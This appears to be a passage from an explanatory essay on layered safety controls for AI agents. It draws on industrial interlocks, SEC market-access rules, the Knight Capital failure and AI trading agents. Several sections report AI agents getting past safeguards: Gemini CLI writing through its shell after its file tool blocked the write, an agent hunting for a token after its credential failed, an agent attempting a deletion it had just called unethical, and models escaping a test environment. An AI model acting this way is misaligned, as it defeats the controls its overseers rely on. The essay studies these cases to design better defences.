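Layers of this kind do not multiply safety in the way that layers at a fuel depot can. There, an alarm and a shutdown guard against the same spill, so one of them is enough to prevent it. In the three-stage design, each layer covers a different danger, so all three have to work. If *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃ are the probabilities that each does its job, Bensalem and colleagues give the lower bound

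P(safe) ≥ p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2

If the probability for each layer is 99%, the overall guarantee is only 97%, and a perfect layer cannot make up for a weak one. The paper acknowledges that nobody can yet supply these probabilities for a real agent. An agent's steps depend on one another, so the usual statistical methods don't apply, and its behaviour changes when the developer replaces the model.

Bensalem and colleagues write that the lowest layer is still necessary in its own right and that checks on intent cannot replace it. They argue against relying on any one layer alone. The bank's caps cannot detect fraud, but they limit the loss when the fraud check misses it. If the fraud goes unnoticed for three days, the company loses at most $30,000, however many forged invoices arrive and however convincing they are.

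This reply works only where harm grows with something the layer can count. A single email with a confidential attachment can do all its damage at once. A low layer can block all email to outside addresses, which may make the agent useless for its job, or it can leave the decision to something that can interpret the message.

### The same command in two states

An operator types "set machine speed to 100 RPM" into a chat window connected to an industrial controller. A light curtain, a row of light beams that detects anyone reaching into the machine, guards the moving parts. The same command is acceptable if the beams are clear but could injure someone whose arm is interrupting them.

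In *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model*, Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman (2026) tested four language models on 15 pairs of cases. The two cases in each pair had the same command but different machine states, which called for opposite answers. The commands covered a filling station, a mixing tank and a safety door, and in 12 pairs the states differed by only one value. The models had to allow or deny each command, first from its text alone, then with the machine's safety rules, and finally with the rules and the current state. A model got credit for a pair only if it answered both cases correctly.

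| Model | Pairs correct, text only | With rules | With rules and state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 1 of 15 | 1 of 15 | 11 of 15 |
| Mistral 7B | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

The three successes without state were luck. Both halves of a pair gave the model identical text, and it happened to answer differently on different tries. No model could reliably do better, because one that always gives the same answer to the same text must be wrong for one of the two states, and one that answers at random gets one of the two right on average.

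Ordinary accuracy scores hid this failure. From the text alone, Mistral 7B allowed every command and Mistral Small denied every command, so neither could distinguish safe cases from unsafe ones. They scored 34% and 66% respectively, only because 17 of the test's 50 cases were safe and 33 were unsafe.

Models could still answer incorrectly after receiving the state they needed. Llama, for example, still denied 94% of cases. When the researchers swapped the two states in each pair, Mistral Small reversed both answers correctly in 14 pairs, so it was responding to the values and not just to the extra text. A simple program that applied the rules got all 15 pairs right, but those rules had also defined the right answers, so its score shows only that the state contained enough information.

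The sample is small. Even if the 15 pairs were a random selection of industrial commands, 13 correct would be compatible with a true rate from about 60% to 98%. The researchers wrote the commands and most of the rules themselves, and gave the models clean, complete and current readings. They scored written answers and did not run any machinery. The models were also small and old by late 2026. Newer ones would probably make better use of the state, but they could not make up for its absence.

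For machines, this result is an argument for low layers, because the state is usually available there. A motor drive measures the motor's speed itself, and a safety circuit can read the light curtain directly. The circuit also keeps checking. If a model approves a command while the beams are clear and a worker reaches in a second later, the approval is out of date. Taukoor and colleagues warn about this gap between check and action and recommend keeping the controller's own interlocks whatever the model decides.

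An agent's low layer often has less of the information it needs than a machine's does. Whether it is safe to delete a database may depend on whether customers are using it, whether a recent backup exists elsewhere, and whether the owner has agreed. The hosting provider may know about the customers, another company may know about the backup, and the owner's agreement may be found only in a conversation. As the result on partial observation showed, a monitor that cannot distinguish a safe state from a dangerous one has to accept some risk or refuse useful work.

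Engineers can narrow the gap by recording the missing fact where the low layer can read it. If the owner marks a database as "live" in the provider's system, the provider can refuse a deletion request even though it knows nothing about the conversation. This works only if the agent can't remove the mark and somebody keeps it accurate.

### When there is no safe state

Stopping a motor or scramming a reactor usually makes it safer, but stopping an AI agent partway through a task can leave a system in a bad state. Suppose an agent is moving customer records from an old database to a new one and deletes each old record as soon as it has copied it. If a safety layer stops the agent halfway, the records are split between the two databases, and the company's software may work with neither. Stopping prevents further damage, but it leaves the system worse off than if the agent had never started or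 had finished.

The fallback controller that keeps an aircraft flying rarely has a counterpart here, because nobody has written a simple, verified program that can finish an arbitrary office task. Engineers can instead arrange the work so that stopping does little harm. A *staged commit* splits a change into steps that each leave the system usable, and puts the irreversible step last:

1. Copy all the records to the new database while the old one stays in use.
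2. Compare the two.
3. Switch the company's software to the new database.
4. Keep the old one unchanged for 30 days.
5. Delete it.

A safety layer can now stop the agent after any of the first four steps without losing a record, as long as the software also carries over changes customers make during the copying. The layer has to guard only the last step closely. But someone has to design these steps in advance, and an agent that improvises its own method may not follow them.

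In reversible operations, the system keeps what it needs to undo a change, such as the previous version of a file. This is more practical in software than in machinery, because a company can easily copy a database before an agent changes it, but nobody can restore a reactor's contents from a spare copy after an explosion. Bensalem and colleagues dismiss correcting an action afterwards as incident response rather than safety, arguing that physical actions generally cannot be undone. That view is too strict for a deleted file that has a protected earlier version.

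People can undo an AI agent's actions only inside systems they control. A company can replace a leaked password but cannot make it secret again. PyPI removed Claude Mythos 5's malicious package, for example, but too late for the systems that had already run it.

For such actions, the remaining substitute is delay. A mail server could hold an agent's outgoing messages for ten minutes, much as Railway now holds deletions for 48 hours. The delay creates a temporary safe state in which a person can still cancel the action, but this helps only if someone checks the queue.

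Waiting can itself be dangerous. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026), a framework for evaluating AI advice to plant operators, treats "hold", "verify" and "escalate" as proper actions when the evidence is poor or the model lacks authority. Each proposed action comes with a record of whether it is reversible and how to recover from it. But Misra and colleagues describe a reactor that loses its cooling while a heat-producing reaction continues, where a model can diagnose the fault correctly and still recommend an action that comes too late. The framework therefore tests consequences over a fixed period, which the model cannot shorten to leave out delayed harm.

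*ADMITBench* evaluates advice without controlling anything, and so far has only two plant profiles, a chemical reactor and a distillation column. Its rules on authority would also suit a safety layer. The plant can narrow what the model may do when sensors degrade, but the model cannot expand its own authority by claiming that the situation requires it.

### Controllers that try another way

Safety engineers mostly calculate the odds of faults that have no goal. The gauge at Buncefield stuck, but it had no goal that would lead it to disable the high-level switch. The odds are different for a controller that pursues a goal. Suppose a safety layer blocks 999 of the 1,000 ways to delete a file. A bug that picks one at random would hit the unblocked way one time in 1,000. An agent that gets an error message may keep trying others, choosing the ones most likely to work, so its chance of finding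 the gap could be far higher.

This can happen even when the agent is not hostile. Gemini CLI and the agent at PocketOS were both trying to finish an ordinary task when Gemini CLI wrote a file through its shell after its file tool blocked the write, and the PocketOS agent searched for a token after its own credential did not work.

Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) likewise caution in *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* that Simplex does not carry over easily to agents, because agents' failures come from neither broken hardware nor explicit logic errors. In one of their tests, a user asked an agent to delete a patient's record "just for fun". The agent answered that this would be unethical and illegal, but then read the patient database several times and tried to run code to delete the record. The researchers saw similar sequences in several models, including GPT-4o and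 Llama 3.1.

The study tested seven models, which are now old, on only four tasks. Its test environment recorded destructive code without blocking it, so the agents never had to get around a block. The experiment shows that a model's written refusal does not reliably limit what it does next, but it is weaker evidence about how persistently a blocked agent would look for another route.

The best reply comes from computer security, where security kernels were designed from the start to deal with hostile programs. Rushby's formula applies whether a command comes from an attacker or a bug. If every route to the protected system passes through the check and the check is correct, an agent can't get around it by trying many variations of a command.

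Failure rates measured under ordinary faults apply less well to AI agents, because a monitor's error rate for single actions can understate the risk when an agent can keep trying. Safety proofs also depend on details that a capable agent can probe, such as the unchecked paths in Son's kernel or the unknown flaw through which OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment. It is therefore more important with a persistent agent to keep the safety layer small and to look for ways around it before the agent does.

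### Stockbrokers and rule 15c3-5

Stock trading gives a precedent that doesn't involve machinery. Investors normally reach an exchange through a broker, who is legally responsible for every order sent under its identifier. By 2010 some brokers let customers' computers send orders to the exchange without going through the broker's systems. With "naked" access, nobody filtered the orders before they reached the exchange.

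The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) explained its objections in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010). Some brokers simply relied on customers' assurances that they had suitable controls. The SEC also calculated what a faulty program could do. At 1,000 orders per second, with 300 shares per order at $20 each, two minutes would produce

1,000 × 120 × 300 × $20 = $720 million

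in unintended orders. Rule 15c3-5, usually called the Market Access Rule, therefore requires checks before an order reaches the market. According to the Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), a broker's controls must be reasonably designed to reject orders that

- would take a customer or the broker itself over a pre-set credit or capital limit;
- exceed suitable limits on price or size, either singly or over a short period;
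- appear to be duplicates.

The rule requires the broker, which is the party closest to the exchange, to keep these controls under its "direct and exclusive control". The broker may hand certain legal checks to a customer that is also a registered broker and knows more about the investor behind the order, but it may not hand over the financial limits.

The SEC also intended the rule to address malicious acts, as well as computer malfunctions and human errors. Traders have money at stake and reasons to want their limits raised, so they resemble a goal-directed agent more than a stuck gauge does, although regulators can also punish a trader afterwards.

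### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, more than a year after brokers had to start complying with the rule, its software ran out of control. The SEC reconstructed the events in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013):

1. Knight wrote new code for its order router, a program that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. The new code reused a flag that had once activated an old function called Power Peg.
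2. A technician installed the code on seven of the router's eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and the eighth server still contained Power Peg.
3. Power Peg had originally stopped once it had filled a customer's order. In 2005 Knight had moved the part that counted the shares, and it never retested the function.
4. When orders with the reused flag reached the eighth server, Power Peg started and kept sending small orders without ever registering that it had finished.

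The router sent millions of orders into the market while processing 212 customer orders. In about 45 minutes, Knight traded more than 397 million shares in 154 stocks. It was left with about $3.5 billion of stock it did not want, and it owed about $3.15 billion of other stock that it had sold without owning. It lost more than $460 million.

Knight's limits were in the wrong place or could not stop anything. Several systems checked orders before they entered the router, but Knight had no adequate check on the orders leaving it. The account that collected the unexplained trades had a $2 million limit, which Knight had not connected to any automatic block. The main monitoring tool relied on people watching a screen. It did not display the limits or raise alarms, and it fell behind when trading was heavy.

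People could not have enforced that limit by hand, because the unwanted positions grew by almost $2.5 million per second on average and would have passed $2 million in less than a second. When staff tried to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, and those servers then began to run Power Peg too. An automatic block at the router's exit would only have had to compare a total with the limit, which required no information about the flag, the eighth server or Power Peg.

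Stopping the router did not make Knight safe either, because the firm still held billions of dollars in positions whose prices could move against it. When a system has no safe state, an early limit matters because it determines how much is left to clean up. But if a low limit had tripped falsely, it would have been expensive, because blocking all orders from a firm of Knight's size would have interrupted many legitimate customers.

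Knight had concluded from its own review that it complied with the rule. Staff had listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but had not asked what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Knight paid $12 million to settle the SEC's first case under the rule (SEC, 2013). Like the Therac-25 accidents, the case cannot show how often such checks succeed.

### How numeric limits go wrong in practice

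Brokers still struggle with these limits, according to the *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) from FINRA, which oversees US brokers. FINRA found that some firms set thresholds at unreasonable levels for their business or exempted certain types of order from price checks. Some used several separate control systems and never added up a customer's activity across them. Others had no procedure to ensure they restored a limit after temporarily raising it. Some let an exchange set their thresholds without understanding how its controls worked.

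FINRA does not report how common each failing is. None of them requires the monitored software to be clever, but a persistent agent could exploit most of them. For example, if a limit applies per account, an agent with access to three accounts can spend three times the limit.

In May 2026 the broker Robinhood (2026) announced that customers could let AI agents trade shares for them, with limited account access and a way to disable an agent instantly. The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases* reported that customers also get a notification after each trade. Robinhood warns that such trading can be "difficult to monitor or stop in real time". A notification has the same weakness as Knight's monitoring screen, because it reaches a person after the trade. The separate account that customers must fund for the agent protects them better, because it limits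 how much of their money the agent can reach even if nobody reads the notifications.

A trading bot called Lobstar Wilde had instructions from its builder to "make no mistakes" but no cap on the size of its transfers. In February 2026 it sent a stranger all the cryptocurrency it held, about $250,000 by its own account, instead of a small tip, according to Finder's *What happens to your money if your AI trading agent makes a mistake*. A cap would have blocked the transfer, and enforcing it would not have required any understanding of tips. Coinbase offers limits on the size of each trade for agents on its platform, as well as on their capital and the assets they may trade.

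Brokers' duties to their customers are less clear when an agent trades within its limits but against the customer's wishes. All five platforms that Finder compared put the risk of bad investment decisions on the customer. In June 2026, two members of Congress asked the SEC for its views on brokers' responsibilities when AI agents trade (Foster and Sherman, 2026).
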